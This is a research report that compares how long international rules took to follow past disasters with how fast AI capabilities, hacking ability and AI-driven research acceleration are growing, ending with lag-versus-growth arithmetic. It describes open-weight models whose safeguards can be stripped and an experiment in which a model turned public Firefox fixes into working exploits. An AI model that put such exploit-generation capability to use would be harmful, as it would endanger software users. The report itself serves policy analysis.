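All seven responses went through a body that existed before the shock, so the presence of an existing body cannot explain why some took much longer than others. The bodies differed in authority. ICAO's Council already had the power to order audits, and it adopted the plan in nine months. But WHO's members also already had the power to adopt binding health regulations, and they took ten years to revise them.

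Other treaties negotiated at the IAEA were also slow. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* describes one on protecting nuclear material from theft. Governments began discussing it after a conference in 1975 and adopted it in 1979, and it entered into force in February 1987. A convention on liability for nuclear damage took from 1963 to 1977 to enter into force. No accident had frightened the IAEA's members before these treaties, as one had in 1986, when the organisation produced two conventions in five months.

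An existing international body is probably most useful when governments distrust each other. The Soviet Union was already a member of the IAEA in 1986, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference called by its Cold War rivals. Governments that agree on a goal can sometimes manage without such a body. One group took about fourteen months to negotiate the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, working outside the UN's usual disarmament forum.

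Prepared drafts better explain the quick cases. The guidelines behind the notification convention were the last stage of much older work. According to Watanabe, the IAEA had a plan from 1959 for arranging help after radiation accidents, signed an assistance agreement with four Nordic countries in 1963 and circulated model agreements in 1967. ICAO's security audits also had a model in its earlier safety audits. In 2002 ministers endorsed security audits that were to be "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized", according to ICAO's *The Creation of the USAP*. ICAO's Assembly had used the same four adjectives for the safety audits, as *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* shows.

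The port security code is an exception, because governments adopted it fifteen months after the 2001 attacks with very little to build on. *Conference resolution 1 and related amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (IMO, 2002), which adopted the code, cites three earlier texts on security, which dealt with protecting passengers, crews and ferries. An existing draft saves time only if governments can accept most of it. WHO had a full draft of new health regulations in January 1998, five years before SARS, but the draft found little support and WHO had to start again.

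Rules that require little of governments tend to pass sooner. Agence Europe (2002) reported a cost estimate for ICAO's audits that works out to only about $90,000 per member state for 2002 to 2004. MARPOL required new equipment on ships and new facilities in ports, and it took more than six years to adopt. But governments adopted the port security code quickly even though it was expensive, because ports that stayed outside it risked losing trade. The cost of complying with a rule therefore has to be compared with the losses from staying out.

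### Blame, borders and major powers

Clear attribution, meaning that everybody knows who or what caused the harm, did not always lead to a fast response. Chernobyl fits the idea that it helps, since nobody could dispute where the radiation came from once the Soviet government had admitted the accident. But the source of the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill was also clear, and MARPOL was the slowest rule in the table. After Lehman Brothers failed, people blamed lenders, regulators, credit-rating agencies and central banks, yet the Basel Committee finished its first standards in little more than two years. Attribution probably matters more for deciding who pays compensation than for writing new rules.

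The evidence better supports harm across borders as an explanation. Of the three best-known reactor accidents, only Chernobyl contaminated other countries, and only Chernobyl led to new treaties. COVID-19 is a counterexample, because it harmed almost every country, yet the Pandemic Agreement is still not open for signature. Shared harm may have made agreement harder, because governments were competing for the same vaccines. The attacks of September 2001 destroyed buildings in only one country, but other governments acted quickly because they feared similar attacks, so expecting harm can have the same effect as suffering it.

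The Security Council could pass its counter-terrorism resolution in seventeen days only because none of its five permanent members objected. The Model Additional Protocol took longer, even though the United States pressed for it and the other recognised nuclear powers eventually accepted it. Many of the objections came from countries without nuclear weapons. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement without the United States. For most rules, support from the major powers matters less for adoption than for wide coverage, which is hard to reach without them.

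### Different rules after the same shock

Comparing rules that followed the same shock is a better test. Chernobyl led to a notification convention in five months and a plant safety convention in more than eight years. Neither attribution nor cross-border harm can explain the gap, because the country responsible and the countries contaminated were the same in both cases. Unlike the plant safety rules, the notification rules were already largely drafted and put little burden on states.

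WHO's members adopted amendments to the health regulations a year before the pandemic treaty, after dropping many of the contested proposals. The same committee used the same procedure for all the bank rules, but the first package took a little over two years and the last took more than nine. The last package restricted the models big banks used to calculate their own capital requirements.

On this evidence, the time to adoption depends mainly on how much of the text governments have already accepted and how much it requires of them. The comparison is imperfect because governments choose to do the easy part first. When they turn to the later rule, the subject matter is harder and attention is fading, and the effects of the two are difficult to separate.

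### What a low threshold can do

Entry-into-force thresholds and opt-out rules affect only the wait after adoption, but their effect on that wait is large. The notification convention, with its threshold of three states, took effect one month after adoption, while MARPOL, with its tonnage condition, took almost ten years. Governments put the port security code's rules for ports into an existing convention on ships because that convention "offered the speediest means" of bringing them into force, according to the code's preamble, as published by the Latvian legal database Likumi.lv. The health regulations also had an opt-out rule, but it could not shorten the ten years before adoption.

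A treaty that needs few parties to enter into force can look better supported than it is. The 1986 convention on emergency assistance was in force when it had only four parties, three of them from one country. The IAEA's list shows that the four were Norway, the Soviet Union, and the Soviet republics of Byelorussia and Ukraine, which could join separately.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered a more general explanation in 1984, in a book about how issues reach the agenda of the US government. In his account, three things happen largely separately. People come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work out possible solutions, and the political mood and the people in power change. A major change becomes possible when all three coincide, in what Kingdon called a policy window. These windows are short, and somebody has to use them. He used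 the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who invest time and reputation in a proposal and wait for a chance to attach it to a problem.

The account leads to a prediction about lags. A shock makes the problem obvious on the first day, so the wait depends on whichever of the other two comes last:

time to adoption ≈ the longer of the time until a workable solution is ready and the time until politics allows it, provided attention lasts that long

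Suppose governments stay alarmed for two years after an accident. If experts have a solution ready in six months and opposition fades after twelve, a rule should follow after about a year. If the solution takes three years, governments are no longer alarmed when it is ready, and they shelve the draft until the next accident. The delay between an accident and a new rule should therefore be either short or very long, and governments should quickly finish work left over from one accident after a second one.

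In several cases, a crisis led states to advance work they had already begun. They turned the guidelines written after Three Mile Island into treaties within months of Chernobyl. They revived the stalled MARPOL convention fourteen months after the *Argo Merchant* spill. After SARS, they renewed work on the revision of the health regulations, which had repeatedly missed its deadlines.

Other cases do not fit the theory. It explains rules that pass quickly in a short window and drafts that wait decades, but three of the seven adoptions in the table took between five and seven years. The Model Additional Protocol took nearly six years of fairly continuous work. North Korea's refusal of an inspection in 1993 may have kept the window open, as a defender of the theory could reply. But if observers judge that the politics were favourable because a rule passed, no case could disprove the theory.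 A fair test would have to measure the political mood before anyone knew the outcome.

Kingdon also wrote about a single government. A treaty needs a window at the negotiations and then another in each country that has to ratify it, and by then the shock may be years in the past. This would explain why so many of the lags in the table grew after adoption.

A second challenge is that many treaties change without any shock. Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, studied 371 environmental agreements and the protocols and amendments that states added to them. They point out that international institutions often change through small refinements, whereas many theories of institutional change expect large steps after an outside shock. The 1979 convention on migratory species, for instance, was first changed after six years and then changed ten more times. Agreements with stronger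 institutions, and those whose drafters had planned for later changes, changed more often. This is a statistical association, and states may build strong institutions where they already expect to make changes.

### The ozone layer as an outside check

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is not one of the seven cases, so it can serve as a check on them. It limited production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica was thinning severely each spring. States adopted the protocol on 16 September 1987, two years and four months later, which is almost exactly the median lag in the table.

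The work began long before the discovery of the ozone hole. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone in 1974, and the chemical industry fought regulation for most of the following decade. Governments started negotiating under the UN Environment Programme in 1982. In March 1985, two months before the report on the hole, they adopted a framework convention that set no limits on CFCs but created a forum for negotiating them. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, accepted the idea of international limits. The Reagan administration, which usually opposed regulation, supported a strong treaty. Governments adopted the treaty in 1987, thirteen years after the hypothesis was published.

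Kingdon's account fits this history well, because the ozone hole made an old problem urgent when a forum, a proposal and political support were already in place or nearly so. The case is also further evidence that preparation matters.

Two of the other proposed causes, clear attribution and the threshold for entry into force, explain the Montreal Protocol's speed less well. When states adopted the protocol, scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs were causing the ozone hole, so clear attribution was not necessary. A strict threshold causes delay only when the states needed to meet it hesitate. The protocol needed at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption, yet it entered into force on 1 January 1989, fifteen and a half months after adoption, about as quickly as IMO's opt-out amendments on tanker hulls.

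Wide coverage took longer here too. China and India, with more than a third of the world's population, at first refused to ratify because the protocol offered developing countries no money or technology. In 1990 the parties added a funding mechanism, partly in response to these refusals, according to Laurens and colleagues.

### Ratification in larger samples

Statistical studies include many more treaties than these few histories, but they mostly measure the time between adoption and ratification, and few of the treaties they cover followed a single disaster.

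In *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, Korula (1992) measured how long 61 environmental treaties adopted after 1972 took to come into effect for 31 European parties, including the European Community. The average time from adoption was 4.2 years, and the averages for individual parties ranged from 3.0 to 6.5. Treaties on the atmosphere took 2.5 years on average and those on river and sea pollution 5.2, so MARPOL belonged to a slow group. The Nordic countries averaged 3.5 years and the rest of Europe 4.3, but Korula found no significant difference between eastern and western Europe.

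The true figures must be higher, because the sample includes only treaties already in force and only the countries that had accepted them. It omits the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, which states adopted in 1982 but had still not brought into force ten years later. Korula cites an earlier study of 33 global agreements that found an average of 5.8 years and has the same weakness.

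A later dataset avoids part of this problem by including countries that had not ratified. It covers 255 environmental treaties opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000.

| Time since the treaty opened | Average number of countries that had ratified |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 |
| 2 years | 8 |
| 3 years | 12 |
| 4 years | 15 |
| 5 years | 17 |
| By the end of the study period | 30 |

In a treaty's first few years, a country that had not yet ratified it had about a 2 per cent chance of doing so each year. The chance fell to about 1 per cent from the fourth year and close to zero after the sixteenth. These numbers are low partly because more than half of the treaties had a regional focus and were of little interest to most countries. The decline still suggests that a country that does not ratify a treaty early will probably never ratify it.

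When the share of a region's countries that had ratified a treaty was ten percentage points higher, the odds that another country there would ratify it were about a third higher, although neighbours may simply have similar interests. By the end of the period, the average country had ratified 35 of the 255 treaties. France and Germany had each ratified 132, the United States 74, China 50 and India 49.

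*Environmental ratification moves* (2024) uses 4,467 ratification dates for 51 environmental treaties adopted between 1958 and 2018. The median delay differed greatly between treaties. It was 328 days for the Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, and 4,812 days, or about thirteen years, for a 1997 convention on the use of international rivers. No sudden disaster preceded the Paris Agreement, but it lets each government set its own target, which makes joining easier. A few very late ratifications pull the average delay well above the median. As in Korula's study, the medians leave out countries that never ratified, and most countries had ratified fewer than half of the treaties.

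### Signing is easier than ratifying

Governments often sign a treaty soon after a shock and then take years to ratify it. The 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism had 42 signatories before the attacks of September 2001 and 131 three months later. Many of these countries then took a long time to ratify it, according to Elsig and Milewicz in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*.

Elsig and Milewicz think that diplomats who help to write a treaty become attached to it and persuade their governments to sign. They tested this on 52 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005, using the size of a country's mission to the United Nations as a rough measure of its part in the talks. With each additional diplomat, a country was between 0.8 and 1.9 per cent more likely to sign at any given time, but there was no significant effect on ratification. For 13 prominent treaties, they could use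 the size of the delegation itself. With each additional delegate, a country was 1.5 to 5.3 per cent more likely to sign, again with no reliable effect on ratification. Countries that care more about a treaty may also send more people, so the diplomats' attachment need not be the cause.

The nuclear notification convention had the same gap between signing and agreeing to be bound. Of the states on the IAEA's 1996 list, 49 had signed on the first day, but only 10 of those had agreed to be bound within a year. It took until January 1990 for half of them to do so, and 11 still hadn't by the end of 1996, including Belgium, which has nuclear power plants.

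Such delays often have mundane causes. Korula summarises a League of Nations inquiry that attributed states' failure to ratify treaties to slow administration, poor preparation, crowded parliamentary timetables, the need for new laws or spending, and lack of interest. A crisis can move a treaty up the timetable, but only while ministers and members of parliament still care about it.

### What seven famous cases can support

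Laurens and colleagues warn that it is hard to generalise from studies that follow a few prominent treaties over time. The most serious problem with the seven cases here is the shocks they leave out. The Three Mile Island accident, the 2014 Ebola epidemic and the Fukushima accident belong to the same fields, but none led directly to a new binding international rule on the problem it had exposed. Counting them as lags longer than any in the table raises the median time to adoption from two years and three months to about five and a half years for all ten shocks. Even this is probably too short, because most crises after which states did nothing are less well remembered than these three.

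Very short and very long lags also attract more attention than ordinary ones. Writers cite Chernobyl because the response was so quick and MARPOL because it was so slow.

The median lag also depends heavily on which rule represents each shock. For the seven shocks, it is six and a half months when measured to the earliest formal step, such as the creation of the Financial Stability Board or the first WHO resolution on SARS, and five years and ten months when measured to the slowest major rule, such as the plant safety convention or the final Basel package. Anyone who quotes a typical lag should say which kind of rule it refers to.

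With only seven cases, a supposed cause could also match the pattern by chance. If the four quickest adoptions count as fast and the other three as slow, a cause present in four cases at random has a 1 in 35 probability of matching exactly the four fast ones. Testing seven such causes would give about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck. The cases are also not independent, because the IAEA and WHO each account for two of them and governments had learned from earlier efforts.

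Seven cases can still disprove a claim that allows no exceptions. MARPOL shows that a clear culprit does not guarantee a quick response, and the port security code shows that governments can act quickly without a full draft. The seven cases also give a rough range for prediction. If an eighth shock came from the same pool and led to a rule, there would be a one in eight chance that adoption would take less than five months and the same chance that it would take more than six years and seven and a half months. There would be a three in four chance of a time in between, and seven cases cannot narrow that range much further.

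## How fast AI capabilities and harms could grow

None of the seven cases produced a new rule that reached most of the states that mattered within two years of the shock. Whether two years is a long time for AI depends on what is growing, because the resources companies put into AI, the best models' abilities, the number of people who can use those abilities and the harm they cause all change at different speeds.

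### Why a doubling does not carry over

Companies improve their models partly by using more computing power. But they divide their chips between training new models, running experiments and serving customers, so doubling the number of chips may not double the computation used in training. Test scores also tend to rise by a similar amount each time training computation doubles, so steady improvement requires exponential growth in computing power. Better training methods, however, can improve a model without extra chips.

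A new AI ability does not spread automatically, because a company may keep its best model to itself or charge more than most people can pay. An older ability can reach millions of new users when its price falls.

Harm also depends on who uses an AI capability and how well others defend themselves. Suppose 1,000 hackers each attack ten companies a year and succeed once in a hundred attempts, causing 100 break-ins. If AI doubles both the number of hackers and their success rate, there will be 400 break-ins. If companies then use AI to fix three quarters of the flaws that hackers rely on, the number falls back to 100. Rare disasters are harder to track, because the chance of one can rise for years without affecting the statistics.

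### Chips and the capacity to run agents

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by a research group that tracks trends in AI. The doubling time follows from the yearly growth:

12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 9 months

In 2023 growth was about sixfold, as companies bought Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

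The capacity to run AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, is growing faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip handles such work. It estimated that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

This does not mean that 4.6 times as many people can use agents, because an agent that works for hours needs far more computation than a chatbot answering one question. Epoch AI warns that demand for computation may soon exceed supply. The best models would then become more expensive, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Since small models are improving quickly, those users might still be able to do everything they can do with AI now, but they would be further behind the people who could pay for the best models.

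### The length of task that models complete

The best-known measure of ability comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the time they need as a measure of difficulty. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

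chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's "50 per cent time horizon" and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task, an 80 per cent chance for a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance for a sixteen-hour task. Its horizon at 80 per cent reliability is therefore one hour.

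The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent works by itself, and agents usually finish faster. A model with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas most work involves other people and knowledge of what happened before. A two-hour task in the test is closer to what a new freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

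The horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). It has grown faster since 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time at four to four and a half months. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, compared with fourfold growth when doubling every six months.

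The test has become less reliable as models have improved. METR estimated a horizon of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in early 2026, but the true figure could have been from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above sixteen hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One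 reason models are weaker at judgement is that companies train them by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check the answers.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than increasing it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth may look more impressive than it was, but this matters less for the latest models, which are well past that range.

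METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The check could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the doubling time too.

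*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that no scale of AI ability has equal units like the degrees on a thermometer. Without such a scale, nobody can say whether general ability is growing exponentially. The time horizon still supports a narrower claim about the length of certain tasks models can complete, but it cannot show how much more dangerous or useful a model has become.

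### From test tasks to real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of its researchers' tasks that the company's agents completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October.

The odds of success are a better measure of growth than the share, which cannot keep doubling because a third doubling from 23 per cent would pass 100. The odds rose from about 0.30 to 0.85. On METR's curve with k equal to 1, this would mean the horizon grew almost threefold in seven months, doubling about every four and a half months. The calculation is rough, but it is close to the recent trend in METR's tests.

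The average combines tasks with very different success rates. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the tasks that involved writing code to run models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, so if they gave them harder work in October than in March, the agents improved more than the figures suggest.

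In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) draws a much less dramatic conclusion from the same data. Naam compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time inside companies with the length that METR's trend implies for the same models. The trend implies tasks 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam also finds that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the trend from June to October.

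Some gap was to be expected, because METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or twenty months at one doubling every four months. Forecasts that use the trend to predict when AI will gain a real-world ability could therefore be about twenty months too early, or more if the gap keeps widening.

### Hacking and the spread of dangerous abilities

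Hacking is the best-measured dangerous AI ability. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks using a method like METR's and found that the length of hacking task they could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. For one model, that length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers let it process five times as much text. A test on a small budget can therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

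Progress can also come in jumps. In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of its hacking skill. According to AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

A company can restrict access to a closed model because the model runs on the company's own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and keep a copy, so its developer cannot withdraw it. The time open models take to match closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long restrictions can limit access to a capability.

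| Ability | How far open models trail the best closed ones | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| General | 4 months on average since January 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 | AISI, summer 2026 |
| Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

The AISI figures come from The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher number in October is not evidence that the gap has widened again.

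AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. A short gap is most dangerous where repairs are slow. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes for six releases into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

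So far, AI's growing hacking ability has not clearly led to more harm to the public. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026, after Anthropic released a powerful model, Claude Fable 5, for general use. They detected no increase in incidents. But three months is short, and polls of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and governments.

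### When AI speeds up AI research

All these trends could steepen if AI helps to develop its successors. METR spent eleven weeks studying whether this was happening at Anthropic, reading internal data and interviewing staff. Scores on one of the company's internal measures had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

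METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and thought that growth in training computation did not explain it. Outsiders cannot fully check this reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

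If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

An advance that used to take twelve months would then take about seven. If each advance made research another fifth faster, the next one would take just under six months and the one after that just under five. The intervals would keep shrinking even if the supply of chips didn't grow.

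This argument holds only if later advances do not become much harder. If each one required a fifth more work than the last, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra speed, and each would still take seven months. Researchers may also have to wait for computing time to test their ideas, however quickly AI writes the code. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but much of the evidence for this is also secret.

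OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days, and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But it also says that overall progress will probably grow more slowly than measures such as the amount of code OpenAI's researchers write. People at the company still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

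### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published one of the most detailed recent predictions, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as roughly the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

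Their methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | Progress keeps its recent pace |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 | Automation continues to rise as before |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff judge their own productivity correctly |
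| The group's full model, fitted to a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | METR's estimate is right and AI speeds up research further |

The methods are less independent than they look, because most of them extend measurements from a few companies over a short period. The METR study was the largest single influence on the new forecast, so if its estimate of the speed-up is too high, the forecast probably is too. The forecasters also want companies to pause development, although they previously moved their predicted dates later when the evidence supported it.

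*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes problems with forecasts based on METR's time horizon. It points out that nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether each doubling should come faster than the last, and the answer can change the forecast date a great deal.

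A much larger but now old survey gave far later dates. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Such a large gap between similar questions suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

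The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with the support of some thirty governments, says that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly have slowed, continued at its current rate or accelerated sharply, for example because AI speeds up research. This range is less useful than a single date to someone setting a deadline, but it reflects the disagreement among experts better than a median forecast would.

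### The case for slow effects

Even if the AI Futures Project is right about research, the rest of the world may change much more slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, getting people and firms to use them, and making the wider changes needed to get the full benefit from them. Each stage has its own limits, and they expect the full economic and social effects to take decades.

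Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned buildings and reorganised work around many small motors, which took about forty years. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system must also change its procedures, train people and decide who is responsible for mistakes. In fields where errors can kill, regulators and customers also want evidence that the system is safe, and collecting it takes time however capable the model is.

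Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that faster research inside AI companies would remove these limits. A model can learn to write code from automatic checks, but it may need real experience to learn how an organisation works. Organisations will not let an unreliable system experiment freely. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks in November, and he welcomed the move towards such tests.

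*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that almost 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used chatbots and similar tools in August 2024, but that these tools assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Use has grown since, but the survey shows how far heavy use at work can lag behind casual use.

The argument is strongest for harms that require wide use, such as mass unemployment, and weaker for misuse, because a criminal group can use AI without getting regulatory approval or reorganizing a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, and that most protection should come from measures outside the model, such as better security software. But slow institutions also delay those measures. In the Firefox experiment, the danger came from the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it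 to users.

AI companies themselves are adopting the technology very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled roughly every month. Risks from AI research could therefore grow quickly inside a few companies while the average business changes little.

### How past forecasts turned out

Some well-known forecasts of AI progress have been far too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how models would score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by mid-2022, but models reached about 50 per cent (Steinhardt, *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, 2022). In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance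 of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Both examples come from mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check, so forecasts for other work may have missed by less.

A more recent forecast was also too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about twelve hours, and by early March Cotra considered the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

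The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was too fast at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. But the group now infers from METR's study that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, and in August 2026 even its most aggressive model put the chance of that at less than 4 per cent.

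The forecasts that proved too low are a good reason to distrust predictions that AI progress will slow down soon. They are weaker evidence about harm, because test scores can rise quickly without a similar rise in damage. For example, cyber incidents among American adults did not rise sharply in the summer of 2026, even though AI models had improved quickly.

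## The historical lags set against the pace of AI

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If it kept doing so after a future AI crisis, simple arithmetic would show how much it had grown by the time states had a new rule. For a lag of L months and a doubling time of d months:

growth = 2^(L ÷ d)

States adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after the Chernobyl explosion. With a doubling time of nine months, the computing power sold each quarter would grow by about half in five months (2^(5/9) ≈ 1.5). The table gives the same calculation for longer lags and for two faster trends, in the capacity to run AI agents and in the length of the software tasks that models complete in METR's tests.

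| Lag | Months | Chips sold (doubling every 9 months) | Agent capacity (5½ months) | Task length (4 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl to adoption of the notification convention | 5 | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 2001 attacks to the first airport audit | 14 | 2.9-fold | 5.8-fold | 11-fold |
| Lehman's failure to adoption of Basel III | 27 | 8-fold | 30-fold | 108-fold |
| SARS alert to binding health regulations | 51 | 51-fold | About 620-fold | About 6,900-fold |

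Suppose governments respond to a crisis by planning an inspectorate for AI chips, when manufacturers sell a million chips a quarter. If the inspectors start work after 14 months, they will face quarterly sales with the computing power of 2.9 million of the old chips. If they start after 51 months, the figure will be 51 million. The planned staff and budget would then be far too small, unless the work depended mainly on the number of companies or data centres, which may grow more slowly.

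Negotiators can correct such a plan until they adopt the text. After SARS, adopting the new regulations took about 26 of the 51 months, and at the current pace chip sales would grow 7.6-fold in that time. Sales would grow another 6.7-fold in the 25 months between adoption and the regulations taking effect, when governments could no longer easily change the text. An AI treaty would therefore need a quick way to update its numbers after adoption.

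These figures don't measure harm, and a danger may appear suddenly once AI passes some threshold. Nobody knows how much computing power a model would need to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If it needed three times today's computing power, getting there at the current pace would take just over 14 months, about as long as ICAO took to begin its security audits. If it needed a thousand times as much, getting there would take seven and a half years.

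### Why the sum fails for MARPOL

MARPOL entered into force 198 months after the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*. Over that period, the formula gives 22 doublings, or growth in computing power of about 4.4 million times. At today's prices, a company that now spends $1 billion a quarter on chips would have to spend $4.4 quadrillion a quarter to match that growth, about forty times the world's yearly output. Even if computing power became a thousand times cheaper, the company would need $4.4 trillion a quarter.

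A small error in the doubling time also makes an enormous difference over such a long period. With a doubling time of eight months instead of nine, the result for MARPOL is 29 million, and with ten months it is less than one million. The same change barely affects the result for Chernobyl, which stays between 1.4 and 1.5. The result for SARS ranges from 34 to 83, so it is only a rough guide. The SARS figure for task length is even less reliable. If models can now complete tasks that take a person sixteen hours, 6,900-fold growth would mean tasks that take 55 working years, which METR has no way to test.

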